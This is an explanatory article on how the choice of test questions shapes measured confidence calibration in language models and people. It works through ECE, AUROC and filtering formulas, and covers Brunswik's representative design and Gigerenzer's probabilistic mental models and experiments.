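# Representative sampling of test questions when measuring how well AI systems know their own reliability

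## Confidence, accuracy and the choice of test questions

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, give wrong answers in much the same tone as right ones. People who cannot check every answer need some sign of which to trust, and a program that acts without supervision needs a signal for when to stop. Researchers therefore test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They often report that models are overconfident, meaning that their confidence is higher than their accuracy.

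A measurement of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends on the questions as well as on the model. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions in a day, states 90% confidence in every answer and gets 900 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly. A researcher then builds a test from that day's questions, keeping all 100 that the assistant got wrong, because they look instructive, and adding 100 that it got right. On this test the assistant still states 90% confidence in every answer but gets only half of them right, so it looks overconfident by 40 percentage points, although the assistant has not changed.

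Many researchers look for hard or surprising test questions, which can mislead people whose usual clues work well elsewhere. For example, someone who judges latitude by climate may wrongly answer that New York is farther north than Rome, because New York has colder winters. Psychologists have argued since 1991 over how much of the overconfidence they had measured in people came from questions like this.

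### How researchers read a model's confidence

The simplest method is to ask for stated confidence, which is the probability that a person or model gives that its own answer is correct. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had models give a number between 0 and 1 for each option of a multiple-choice question, and rescaled the numbers when they did not add up to 1. Confidence can be requested before or after the model answers, and *Beyond Calibration* (2026) does both. In the first case, the model is given a problem and has to estimate its chance of success without solving it. In the second, it is shown its own answer and has to estimate how likely that answer is to be correct. Stated confidence is the form that ordinary users can get for themselves, so it is the natural one to test when people rely on a model for advice.

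An estimate made before a task helps in deciding whether to begin it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. To maximise expected profit, a model should accept a contract when its chance of success exceeds L/(G + L), where G is the gain from success and L is the loss from failure. That threshold is one half for these contracts, and 90% when a failure costs nine times what a success earns. A model that overrates its chances will take on work it should decline. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they reply, can finish a short task before giving their forecast of it, so Barkan and colleagues set the hidden reasoning to zero for single-step tasks.

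Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes. A language model writes in small units of text called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. When it answers a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D can serve as its confidence in each option. For open questions, Steyvers and Peters (2025) describe a method called P(True) in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. The model writes an answer, and the researcher then asks it whether the answer is true and compares the probabilities of "true" and "false". Engineers can use confidence signals in a product to decide when a model should look up outside documents or hand a question to another model, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) mention in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*. Cash, Oppenheimer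 and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* that token probabilities are of little use to the typical user, who would not know how to find or interpret them.

When researchers can't access a model's internal numbers, they can ask it the same question several times instead. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) samples three more answers to each question and uses the share that match the original as the confidence score. A model that keeps changing its answer therefore gets a low score, even if it says it is confident.

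Abstention is a yes-or-no measure of confidence, in which the model either answers or replies that it does not know. Researchers count how often it declines questions that it cannot answer and how often it declines ones that it can. They can also set the cut-off themselves, by discarding answers below some level of confidence and checking the accuracy of the rest. Abstention matters most where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. One weakness of abstention as a measure of self-knowledge is that it mixes confidence with caution. Two models may both put their chance of being right at 60%, yet one may answer while the other declines.

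Finally, a model can forecast its total score. Cash and colleagues had people and chatbots predict the winners of American football games and then estimate how many of their predictions would be correct. Such a forecast can help someone decide whether to give a model a whole batch of work, but it cannot show which items the model is likely to get wrong.

*I-CALM* (2026) notes that a model's internal probabilities and stated confidence are not identical, so a finding about one may not hold for the other. Asking for a confidence figure can also change which option the model picks. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) therefore scores the confidence from each prompt against the answers that the same prompt produced.

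### The basic measures, worked on ten answers

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct. The idea comes from research on people. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions* gives the example of a person who decides whether the Suez or the Panama Canal is longer and then states the probability that the choice is right. Calibration cannot be judged from one such answer because it is a property of many answers taken together.

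Take an invented model that has answered ten questions, with the following record.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Confidence minus share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| All ten (mean 0.74) | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | +0.04 |

The overconfidence score is mean stated confidence minus the share of answers that are correct. For N answers, where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong,

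$$\text{overconfidence score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i).$$

A negative score means underconfidence. Here the score is 0.74 − 0.70 = +0.04. The table shows that the model was overconfident at the 0.8 level and underconfident at the other two. These errors largely cancelled, so the score looks close to ideal.

Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this cancelling. It sorts the answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers, nₘ, in each bin:

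$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

With each row of the table as a bin, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.20. This shows that confidence matches accuracy poorly, but not whether the system is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael and colleagues also report an overconfidence score.

ECE also depends on the bins, a weakness that Li and colleagues note. If the ten answers go into just two bins, above and below 0.5, the ECE falls to 0.12. With a single bin it is 0.04, which is the size of the overconfidence score and the lowest value any choice of bins can give. Small samples tend to raise ECE. Two answers at 0.3 can only be 0%, 50% or 100% correct, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap there. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so chance gaps add up instead of averaging out, and real estimates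 need far more than ten answers.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence. Psychologists also call it resolution, or metacognitive sensitivity. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The ten answers form 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 14 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, and the two are tied in 5. The AUROC is (14 + 5/2)/21, or 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

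Good discrimination can coexist with very poor calibration. Koriat's *When Reality Is Out of Focus* describes a hypothetical person who is right 60% of the time and gives 0.90 to every correct answer and 0.89 to every wrong one. These ratings separate right from wrong answers perfectly, but the overconfidence score is about +0.30. Conversely, a model that is right 70% of the time and gives 0.70 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify its mistakes. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between cᵢ and yᵢ, reflects both calibration and discrimination. For the ten answers it is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for a model that always gives 0.5.

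The other readings can be applied to the same record. If the model abstained whenever its confidence was below 0.5, it would answer eight questions and get six right, raising its accuracy from 70% to 75%. With a cut-off of 0.85, it would answer four and get them all right. The model's forecast of its total score need not equal the sum of its stated confidences, which is 7.4. If it forecast eight out of ten, it would overestimate its score by one.

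### Sampling questions as well as participants

None of these formulas includes where the questions came from, so that information has to come from the design of the test. The target population is the full set of questions or tasks to which a researcher wants the result to apply, such as everything users ask an assistant in deployment. A representative set consists of questions the researcher draws at random from a defined target population. Any other set is a selected set, whether the researcher chose the questions because they were hard, surprising or merely convenient.

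Researchers can have good reasons to select particular kinds of test questions. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Daniel Oppenheimer, one of the researchers on the football study, says that a chatbot asked for the population of London would have searched the web and given a perfect answer with perfect calibration. In three of its five studies, the team asked about future events or hand-drawn pictures, and in the other two it used fact-based questions. Future events and drawings are a sensible place to look for weaknesses. But an average over such questions describes only questions of that kind, and people also ask chatbots for facts that are easy to look up.

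The case for sampling test questions is older than AI testing. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), Egon Brunswik criticized experimental psychologists for taking care over how they sampled people but hardly any over how they sampled the objects and situations they presented to them. Wolf (2005), in *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik's Representative Design*, quotes his complaint about studies with "a pitifully small ecological N", meaning studies that tested a respectable number of participants in very few situations. Brunswik proposed representative design, which samples situations by the same rules that psychologists already accepted for sampling people.

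*Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) gives an example from research on how well people judge the character of others. Psychologists would gather anywhere from 50 to several hundred judges but, all too often, only one person for them to judge, and then report on people's ability to judge others in general. These studies had enough judges to generalise to other judges, but one person was too few to generalise to other people being judged. Hammond's rule is that results generalise only to the circumstances or objects that the researcher has sampled.

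Brunswik used the method himself in a 1944 study of how people perceive size, which Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) describe in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*. For four weeks, an experimenter periodically followed a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random intervals and asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at. The experimenter then measured it. This produced 180 situations from one participant, whereas experiments usually test many participants in a few situations.

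Psychologists objected that nobody can really sample situations. Sampling has become more practical, since computers can record and replay a great many situations and companies that run AI systems hold logs of what users ask. Deciding what to sample from is harder. Brunswik conceded that his own study lacked a precisely defined population of objects, and studies of chatbots face the same problem. Users' requests include ones for poems and for sympathy, which have no correct answer to score. If a researcher keeps only factual questions, the result applies only to factual questions. The researcher must also decide whether to count a popular question once or every time somebody asks it, and that choice affects whether a given set of questions is representative.

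Hammond found another objection more difficult, that many experimenters do not want to generalise and only want to know what happens under the conditions they have set up. This is fair for some claims, since a handful of well-chosen questions is enough to show that a model can be confidently wrong about drug doses. Koriat adds that a representative set can also mislead. The usual clues point to the right answer on most everyday questions, so a random sample contains few cases in which they point the wrong way, and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may look more general than it is. But a claim that a model is overconfident *on average*, or overconfident in use, is about a population of questions, and testing it requires a sample from that population.

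Unlike the studies Brunswik criticised, AI tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of questions. That size can be falsely reassuring, because a score on selected questions may have a narrow margin of error and still not describe anyone's use of the system. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that extra benchmark questions can make an estimate more precise without bringing it any closer to professional work. It recommends basing conclusions about professional tasks on a sample of such tasks, chosen by a written rule and scored against independently prepared criteria.

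### What can change when the questions change

The ten invented answers show that different kinds of selection affect different measures. Suppose a test builder drops the four questions the model answered correctly with 0.9 confidence because they are too easy to be informative. Or suppose the builder looks for failures and ends up with two similar questions in place of each one the model got wrong, both answered wrongly with the same confidence as the original.

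| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten | 0.70 | 0.74 | +0.04 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Four easy questions removed | 0.50 | 0.63 | +0.13 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Failures doubled | 0.54 | 0.72 | +0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

Removing the easy questions also removes the answers that stood out as safe, so the model's apparent discrimination disappears and the AUROC drops to chance. Accuracy within each remaining confidence level is unchanged, since the builder in effect selected on confidence alone. Doubling the failures more than quadruples the overconfidence score but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC compares the confidence of right answers with that of wrong ones, regardless of how many there are of each. A real search for failures is unlikely to increase them in the same proportion at every confidence level. If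 it finds mainly confident mistakes, discrimination will get worse too.

A report that a model is overconfident, or cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, doesn't show which of the report's measures would change with different questions, or by how much. This can be calculated for ten invented answers, but for people and real models it depends on how the test questions were chosen and on what affects the person's or model's confidence.

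## Why selected questions can make a well-adjusted judge look overconfident

By 1991 psychologists had been reporting for about fifteen years that people overestimate what they know. They usually asked people a general-knowledge question with two possible answers, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and then asked how confident they were, from 50% to 100%. Psychologists mostly attributed the overconfidence to faults in the person, such as wishful thinking or looking only for evidence that supports an answer already chosen. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed instead that people are good judges of their own knowledge and that the choice of questions makes them look overconfident.

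### From a question to a confidence level

The theory deals with quick answers to two-option questions. One example, for people in what was then West Germany, is whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. A person first tries to answer from memory. Someone who recalls that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000 can answer "Bonn" with 100% confidence. Simple logic can also settle a question. For example, if the letter P on a car must stand for Poland or Portugal, a person who knows that Polish cars carry PL can rule Poland out. Memory sometimes fails, so some of these certain answers are wrong, which adds to overconfidence at the 100% level. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an estimate that direct recall settles only about 19% of general-knowledge questions.

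When recall fails, the person builds what the theory calls a probabilistic mental model. It begins with a reference class, a familiar set of things that includes both options, such as all the cities in Germany. Within that class, some facts go together with a large population. For example, a city with a team in the Bundesliga, the top German soccer league, is usually larger than a city without one. Facts like this serve as cues. The cue validity of the soccer team is the share of pairs in which the city with a team is the larger one, counting only pairs that the cue separates because one city has a team and the other has none:

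$$v=P(a\text{ is larger than }b\mid a\text{ has a team},\ b\text{ has none}).$$

Gigerenzer and colleagues calculated that this share was 91% for West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in 1988/89. They call the true share "ecological validity" and the version in a person's memory "cue validity." The 91% figure holds only for that class of cities. Comparing Hyderabad with Islamabad requires a different class and different cues.

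Next the person goes through the cues, starting with the most valid, until one of them separates the two cities. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a Bundesliga team or was a state capital. Larger German cities tend to have shorter license plate codes, but these two codes are the same length. The search may end with the fact that Bonn was the national capital. That cue works only for pairs that include Bonn, and its validity is not especially high because Bonn, unlike London or Paris, was not its country's largest city. If no cue separates the cities, the person guesses and states 50% confidence.

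The person picks the city favoured by the first cue they can use, and states the cue's validity, as they remember it, as the probability of being right. Someone who chooses a city because of its soccer team should therefore be about 91% sure, provided they remember the cue's validity accurately. Gigerenzer and colleagues assume that people who have met many members of a class learn such frequencies from experience, and that the average across a group comes close to the truth. They call this "a bold assumption".

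### What happens when a question writer keeps the exceptions

Suppose a person answers 100 pairs drawn at random from all those the soccer cue separates, and the cue points to the larger city in exactly 91 of them. The person follows the cue, states 91% confidence each time, and gets 91 right, so the overconfidence score is zero. A question writer then makes a quiz from the same 100 pairs, keeping all nine in which the city without a team is larger, because they are surprising, and adding nine ordinary pairs. The person still follows the cue and states 91% confidence, but now gets 9 of 18 right. Accuracy falls to 50% and the overconfidence score rises to +0.41, although the person knows as much about German cities as before.

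Removing all the exceptions would make the person look underconfident instead. They would get every remaining pair right at 91% confidence, for a score of −0.09. Some psychologists had blamed overconfidence on misleading questions, such as whether three quarters of the world's cacao comes from Africa or South America, which only 4.8% of people got right. But a test without any misleading questions would also be a selected set. A random sample includes such questions as often as they occur in the class.

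The same bookkeeping works for a test that calls on several cues. Let wᵢ be the share of questions that the person answers with cue i, uᵢ the validity the person remembers, vᵢ the true validity in the reference class, and sᵢ the share of those test questions on which the cue points to the right answer. Then

$$\text{overconfidence score}=\sum_i w_i(u_i-v_i)+\sum_i w_i(v_i-s_i).$$

The first sum is the person's error about the world, and the second is the difference between the test and the world. An ordinary study measures only their total. With a large representative set, sᵢ is close to vᵢ, so the second sum is near zero and any remaining overconfidence comes from the person.

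Hard questions produce overconfidence when they are hard because someone has picked cases in which good cues fail. Difficulty alone does not have this effect. Suppose the only cue separating pairs of cities is a weak one that picks the right city 60% of the time. The questions are hard, but a well-adjusted judge states 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Gigerenzer and colleagues therefore predict no hard-easy effect between two representative sets, even if one is much harder than the other. They also predict more overconfidence on an easier set than on a harder one if someone selected the easier set for trickiness and the harder set is representative. Predictions about basketball games are a useful comparison because nobody can select upcoming games for their surprising results.

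### Why a person can be wrong about each answer and right about the total

Gigerenzer and colleagues describe two wine tasters, K and O. K gives O a bottle on condition that O guesses where the grapes grew. O knows the relevant cues and is usually fairly confident about each wine. But O also knows that K sometimes picks an untypical bottle as a test, and so expects to guess fewer right in the long run than those confidence levels suggest. If K then switches to a random selection of French reds without telling O, O's confidence in each guess will match the results, but O's forecast of the total number of correct guesses will be too low because O still expects some untypical bottles chosen as tests.

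According to the theory in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer, 1991), people answer a single question about cities by drawing on what they know about cities, such as which ones have soccer teams. To estimate how many of the last 50 questions they got right, they instead draw on how they have done on similar tests. Most quizzes include some tricky questions, so that experience already reflects the selection of questions. A typical quiz is representative of quizzes, even though its city pairs are not representative of city pairs in general.

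| Questions | Stated confidence in single answers | Forecast of the total score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical quiz, selected to be tricky | Too high | About right |
| Random sample from a familiar class | About right | Too low |

A further prediction concerns people's estimates of their accuracy at each level of confidence. They should estimate, for example, that fewer than 90% of their "90% confident" answers were right, because they base this estimate too on their record in earlier tests.

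If wishful thinking caused the overconfidence, people who want to seem knowledgeable would overestimate how many questions they got right in total, as well as their chance of being right on each one. They would also do so on randomly chosen questions. The explanations therefore make different predictions, which Gigerenzer and colleagues tested in two experiments.

### Filtering on failure needs no theory of the mind

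A simpler argument reaches a similar result without any assumption about cues. Take all the questions that a person or model answers with confidence p, and suppose that the answers are perfectly calibrated, so that a share p of them is right. A test builder keeps each question answered correctly with probability a and each question answered wrongly with probability b. Out of N questions, about Npa with right answers and N(1 − p)b with wrong answers remain. Accuracy on the finished test is therefore

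$$\text{accuracy after filtering}=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

Suppose p = 0.8, a = 0.25 and b = 1. Out of 100 questions, the judge answers 80 right and 20 wrong. The builder keeps 20 of each, so accuracy falls to 50% while stated confidence stays at 80%. The formula also covers the soccer quiz, with p = 0.91, a = 9/91 and b = 1.

If a filter keeps a fraction a of the questions the system answers correctly and a fraction b of those it gets wrong, it multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b. Its effect on accuracy therefore depends only on that ratio and the original odds. In the first example, odds of 4 to 1 become 1 to 1, so accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. The same filter changes accuracy by different amounts at different levels of confidence.

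| Stated confidence, and accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering (a = 0.25, b = 1) | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.27 | +0.33 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 | +0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | +0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | +0.03 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy is largest in the middle of the scale and shrinks towards certainty, because a calibrated system makes few mistakes at 99% confidence, so the test's builder has few to collect. If a filtered test shows a large gap at that level, either the filter was much harsher than this one or the system was poorly calibrated even on unfiltered questions.

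Filtering can also lower average confidence, which might look as if the model had noticed that the test was harder. Suppose a calibrated model answers 200 questions with 90% confidence and 200 with 60%, so its mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%. The filter from the table keeps 65 questions from the first group and 110 from the second. Mean confidence drops to 71% because more of the 60% answers remain, and accuracy drops to 43%. The model appears to have lowered its confidence slightly, but far too little, even though its confidence on each question is unchanged.

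The derivation applies to both students and language models, whether or not they search through cues. It assumes that the judge was well calibrated before the questions were filtered. If a system was already overconfident, filtering adds to its measured overconfidence, and the test score alone cannot show how much was there before and how much came from filtering. A researcher who knows a and b can undo the effect of filtering by weighting the remaining questions.

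### When the filter and the tested system make different mistakes

So far, the builder has filtered questions using the mistakes of the system under test. Builders often use another system's mistakes instead, such as those of an older model, and then a and b depend on how often the two systems fail on the same questions.

Suppose a new model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence in each answer and gets 800 right. An older model also gets 200 wrong. A test builder keeps all 200 of the older model's failures and a random quarter of its 800 successes, which makes a test of 400 questions. If both models fail on exactly the same questions, the new model gets half of the test wrong. If they share only 120 errors, the test includes those 120 and about 20 of the new model's other 80 errors, which are among the older model's successes. The new model then gets about 140 of the 400 questions wrong,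 so its accuracy is about 65% while its confidence is still 80%.

| Share of the new model's errors that the older model also makes | a | b | New model's accuracy on the test | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 50% | +0.30 |
| 80% | 0.29 | 0.85 | 57.5% | +0.225 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.70 | 65% | +0.15 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.55 | 72.5% | +0.075 |
| 20% (unrelated errors) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 80% | 0 |

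If the two models' errors are unrelated, the filter removes the new model's right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the new model still looks calibrated on a test where the older one gets half the questions wrong. Filtering on a model's own failures can also have less than the full effect, because a model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

The filter makes the new model look overconfident only if the two models' errors coincide *among questions the new model answers with the same confidence*. Both models may fail more often on obscure topics. If the new model's confidence is suitably lower on those topics, this overlap does no harm, because the filter only adds questions on which low confidence is justified. The harm comes from questions that lead both models to wrong answers without lowering the new model's confidence, much as the exceptional city pairs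 looked ordinary to the person with the soccer cue.

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

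These percentages cannot go directly into the table above. They describe pairs of models that have both failed, whereas the filter depends on how often one model fails when the other does. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates the two quantities and defines joint failure as the probability that both models are wrong given that at least one is. In the 60% row of the table, joint failure is 120 out of 280, or 43%.

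Forecasting questions give a rough idea of how large the overlap can be. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people in a crowd. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event misleads every forecaster. Still, with correlations this high, a filter based on one model would probably affect another. But the overlap is too far from complete to justify using a = 0.25 and b = 1 for a model that had no part in the filtering.

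### Whether experience teaches the right validities

The filtering formula starts from calibrated answers. According to the 1991 theory, people's answers would be calibrated because they have learned the cues from a fair sample of the world. If the sample they learned from was unrepresentative, they can be overconfident even on randomly chosen questions. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, describes a woman whose geography teacher gave her an outdated textbook. She is wrong about most of her geography and too sure of it, but she reasoned well from the information she had. A random test would correctly show that her confidence is too high for her accuracy, but it would not show that she is irrational.

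Random questions do not always remove overconfidence. When Dorst drew random pairs from the 20 most populous American cities, people's average confidence was 79.8% and their accuracy 68.0%. This may be because they had learned their cues from a wider class of cities. Having heard of only one of the two cities is a good clue across all American cities, but it is much less useful among the 20 largest, which nearly everyone has heard of. A sample that represents the researcher's chosen class can therefore fail to represent the class people have in mind. Gigerenzer and colleagues list as an open issue for the theory which reference class people use.

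Other psychologists have doubted that people could store such validities. *Psychological Plausibility of the Theory of Probabilistic Mental Models* (Dougherty, Franco-Watkins and Thomas, 2008) argued that the available data make many of the theory's assumptions questionable. *2008 Psych Review* (2009), a blog post that summarises the exchange, gives their main reasons. People would have to work out the validities in advance, which means keeping track of the absence of things such as soccer teams as well as their presence, and people are worse at noticing absences. Cues may also come to mind in the order memory supplies them, for example the most recent first. Another difficulty is the amount of work. *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) quotes Juslin and Persson's figure of 30,627 comparisons to rank nine cues over the 3,403 pairs that 83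 German cities form.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Goldstein replied that the 1991 paper had not committed strongly to frequency counting, and that people rank cues by subjective validities, not by the true ones. When the critics called this vague, the three added that people construct their subjective validities by sampling from memory, so these are not entirely idiosyncratic. The 1991 paper does leave open how people record frequencies. But relying on subjective validities weakens the theory's main prediction, because overconfidence vanishes on random questions only if the subjective validities match the true ones.

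Katsikopoulos and colleagues answered the objection about effort by simulating, in 19 subject areas, a rule that, like the 1991 theory, goes through cues in order and decides by the first one that separates the options. After learning from only seven objects, the best version of the rule chose correctly in 74% of new pairs, close to the 76% it reached after learning from half the objects. Ranking the cues accurately mattered little as long as the rule had the direction of each cue right. So people could choose well without making thousands of comparisons.

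This defends the theory's account of how people choose an answer, but not its account of how sure they are. A few cases can show which way a cue points without showing whether it is right 70% or 90% of the time. Ranking cues on so few cases can even create overconfidence. Suppose two cues are each right 75% of the time, and a person has seen each tested on four pairs. The person trusts whichever cue has the better record so far. That record will average about 87%, because the cue that ranks first has usually been lucky, but the cue will still be right only 75% of the time in the future. A person who learned from a fair but small sample would therefore be overconfident by about 12 points on random questions.

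### Whether a good judge should notice that a test is tricky

Even people whose cues are accurate might deserve blame for ignoring the kind of test they are taking. Dorst replies that a low score is evidence of irrational confidence only if the tester had no relevant information that the person lacked. In Dorst's example, a person gives 50 answers at 80% confidence. The tester thinks the average confidence that the person's evidence supports is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60 to 99, and considers the person substantially overconfident if it is below 75%. If 70% of the answers turn out to be right, the probability of substantial overconfidence rises from 37.5% to 78%. But if the tester knows something about the test, unknown to the person, that should push accuracy 10 points below even a rational person's confidence, the same result lowers the probability to 22%.

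That protects people who could not have known about the selection, but not O, who knows that K likes to pick odd bottles and uses this knowledge when forecasting the total but not when judging a single wine. By the rules of probability, the number of right answers a person should expect is the sum of the probabilities they give to the individual answers. Someone who states 91% on each of 18 questions is committed to expecting about 16 right answers, and if they really expect nine, they should lower some of the 91s.

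Gigerenzer and colleagues reply that a mismatch between confidence and accuracy breaks no law of probability. Richard von Mises held that probability applies only to long series of events, so confidence in a single answer is not a probability. Bruno de Finetti, who regarded probability as personal belief, held that no experience can prove such a belief right or wrong. But de Finetti's view still requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another, and O's are not. Neither view helps someone deciding whether to rely on an answer given with 91% confidence, who needs to know how often such answers are right.

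Elsewhere Gigerenzer makes an argument that counts against O. A parent knows of one child killed by a crocodile in the local river in 100 years, and of a dozen killed by falls from trees. Yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's child. If the parent simply added this death to the count, the river would still look safer than the trees, with two deaths against a dozen, but a sensible parent suspects that crocodiles have moved in. Gigerenzer concludes that a good intuitive statistician checks whether the situation has changed before applying old frequencies. Someone taking a quiz has reason to make the same check.

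Knowing how much to lower one's confidence is harder. Someone who knew that the writer had kept all nine exceptions and only nine ordinary pairs could use the filtering formula and state 50%. Someone who stated 50% on a random set of pairs would still get 91% right and would be underconfident by 41 points. If the two sets look alike, no fixed level of confidence suits both. A language model has the same problem when the questions in a benchmark look just like the ones its users ask.

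## Experiments on people with random and selected questions

Gigerenzer and colleagues tested their predictions on students at the University of Konstanz in West Germany. Every student answered both a typical quiz and a random sample of questions from a familiar class, so differences between groups of people could not explain a gap between the two results.

### The same students on a quiz and on random city pairs

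For the random set, the researchers drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and formed all 300 possible pairs. For each pair, such as Solingen and Heidelberg, students chose the city with more inhabitants. The selected set consisted of 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether the zipper dates from before or after 1920. Eighty students answered all 350 questions. Half of the students started with the city pairs and half with the general-knowledge questions. After each answer, they marked their confidence on a seven-step scale from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certainty).

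In a second experiment, 97 new students answered the quiz and questions about 210 pairs of cities from a new random sample of 21. This time the researchers told them, in writing and aloud, that X% of the answers they gave with X% confidence should be right.

| Experiment and question set | Mean stated confidence | Correct | Overconfidence score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, quiz | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 |
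| First, random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| Second, quiz | 71.6% | 56.2% | +15.4 |
| Second, random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | +2.8 |

In the first experiment, accuracy was 19 points lower on the quiz than on the city questions, but confidence was only 4 points lower. The theory predicts this for a quiz selected to be tricky. When students said they were certain, they were right 72.4% of the time on the quiz and 90.8% of the time on the city questions.

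Students scored −0.9 on the city pairs because two errors cancelled out. They were underconfident when they felt unsure and overconfident when they felt sure. In the second experiment, they were still slightly overconfident on average on the random pairs. Sixty students were overconfident and 37 underconfident, compared with 92 and 5 on the quiz.

The 300 city questions also provide less information than 300 independent questions would. Each of the 25 cities appears in 24 of them, so drawing one city that is much larger or smaller than people think affects 24 answers per student. A margin of error based on differences between students does not account for this, and the gap between −0.9 and +2.8 may be partly due to which cities were drawn.

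### Forecasts of the total score

After every 50 questions in the first experiment, students estimated how many of those 50 they had answered correctly. On average, their estimates were too low by 1.2 answers on the quiz and by about 9 on the city questions, where 71 of the 80 students underestimated their totals. One student guessed 28, 30, 23, 25, 23 and 23 for the six blocks of city questions, and the true scores were 40, 38, 40, 36, 35 and 32. The difference between average confidence and the estimated share of correct answers, which Gigerenzer and colleagues call the confidence-frequency effect, appeared on both sets of questions.

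Students on average underrated their totals on both sets, which counts against wishful thinking as the main cause of overconfidence. The evidence that they knew how well they had done on the quiz is weaker. Their forecasts work out at about 25 out of 50 for the quiz and 27 for the cities, so they expected to get roughly half right on each. This is consistent with the theory, because nobody had told them that the city pairs were a random sample. But a student who had no idea of the total and named a number near the middle of the range would have given much the same forecasts, and would have looked well informed on the quiz only because the true score there happened to be close to half.

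The second experiment is evidence against this simpler explanation, because students who forecast 50 answers at a time noticed much of the difference in difficulty. Their average forecast rose from 52.0% on the quiz to 63.5% on the city questions, while their accuracy rose from 56.8% to 74.5%.

At the end of each experiment, students also estimated what share of their answers at each confidence level was right. In the first experiment, they thought that 73.1% of the answers they had marked 81–90% were right, and the true share was 74.6%. For answers marked 100%, they estimated 93.0%, and the true share was 88.8%. Both estimates were lower than the confidence the students had stated when answering.

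Over all confidence levels and both question sets, these estimates averaged 64.8%, against a true 69.1%. They imply about 227 right answers out of 350, when the true number was about 242. The forecasts for blocks of 50 fell much further short, adding up to about 185. According to the theory, students based both kinds of estimate on their record in earlier quizzes, so the two should have agreed better. Perhaps seeing the confidence scale led students to give higher numbers when they made the estimates by confidence level.

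In the second experiment, 67 students estimated that fewer than 100% of their "100% confident" answers were right. When the researchers pointed out that this went against the instructions, most replied that they had been certain each time. They knew that some of these answers would be wrong, but not which ones. They could still have given each one a confidence of 95%, which would have allowed for some mistakes without identifying them.

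The confidence-frequency effect became much smaller when students forecast only a few answers at a time. In the second experiment, different groups made a forecast after every 50, 10, 5 or 2 answers. The gap between confidence and forecast fell from 18.9 points with 50 answers per forecast to 6.9 with 2 on the quiz, and from 15.7 to 3.3 on the cities. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that people can remember how sure they were of their last two answers and use that for the forecast.

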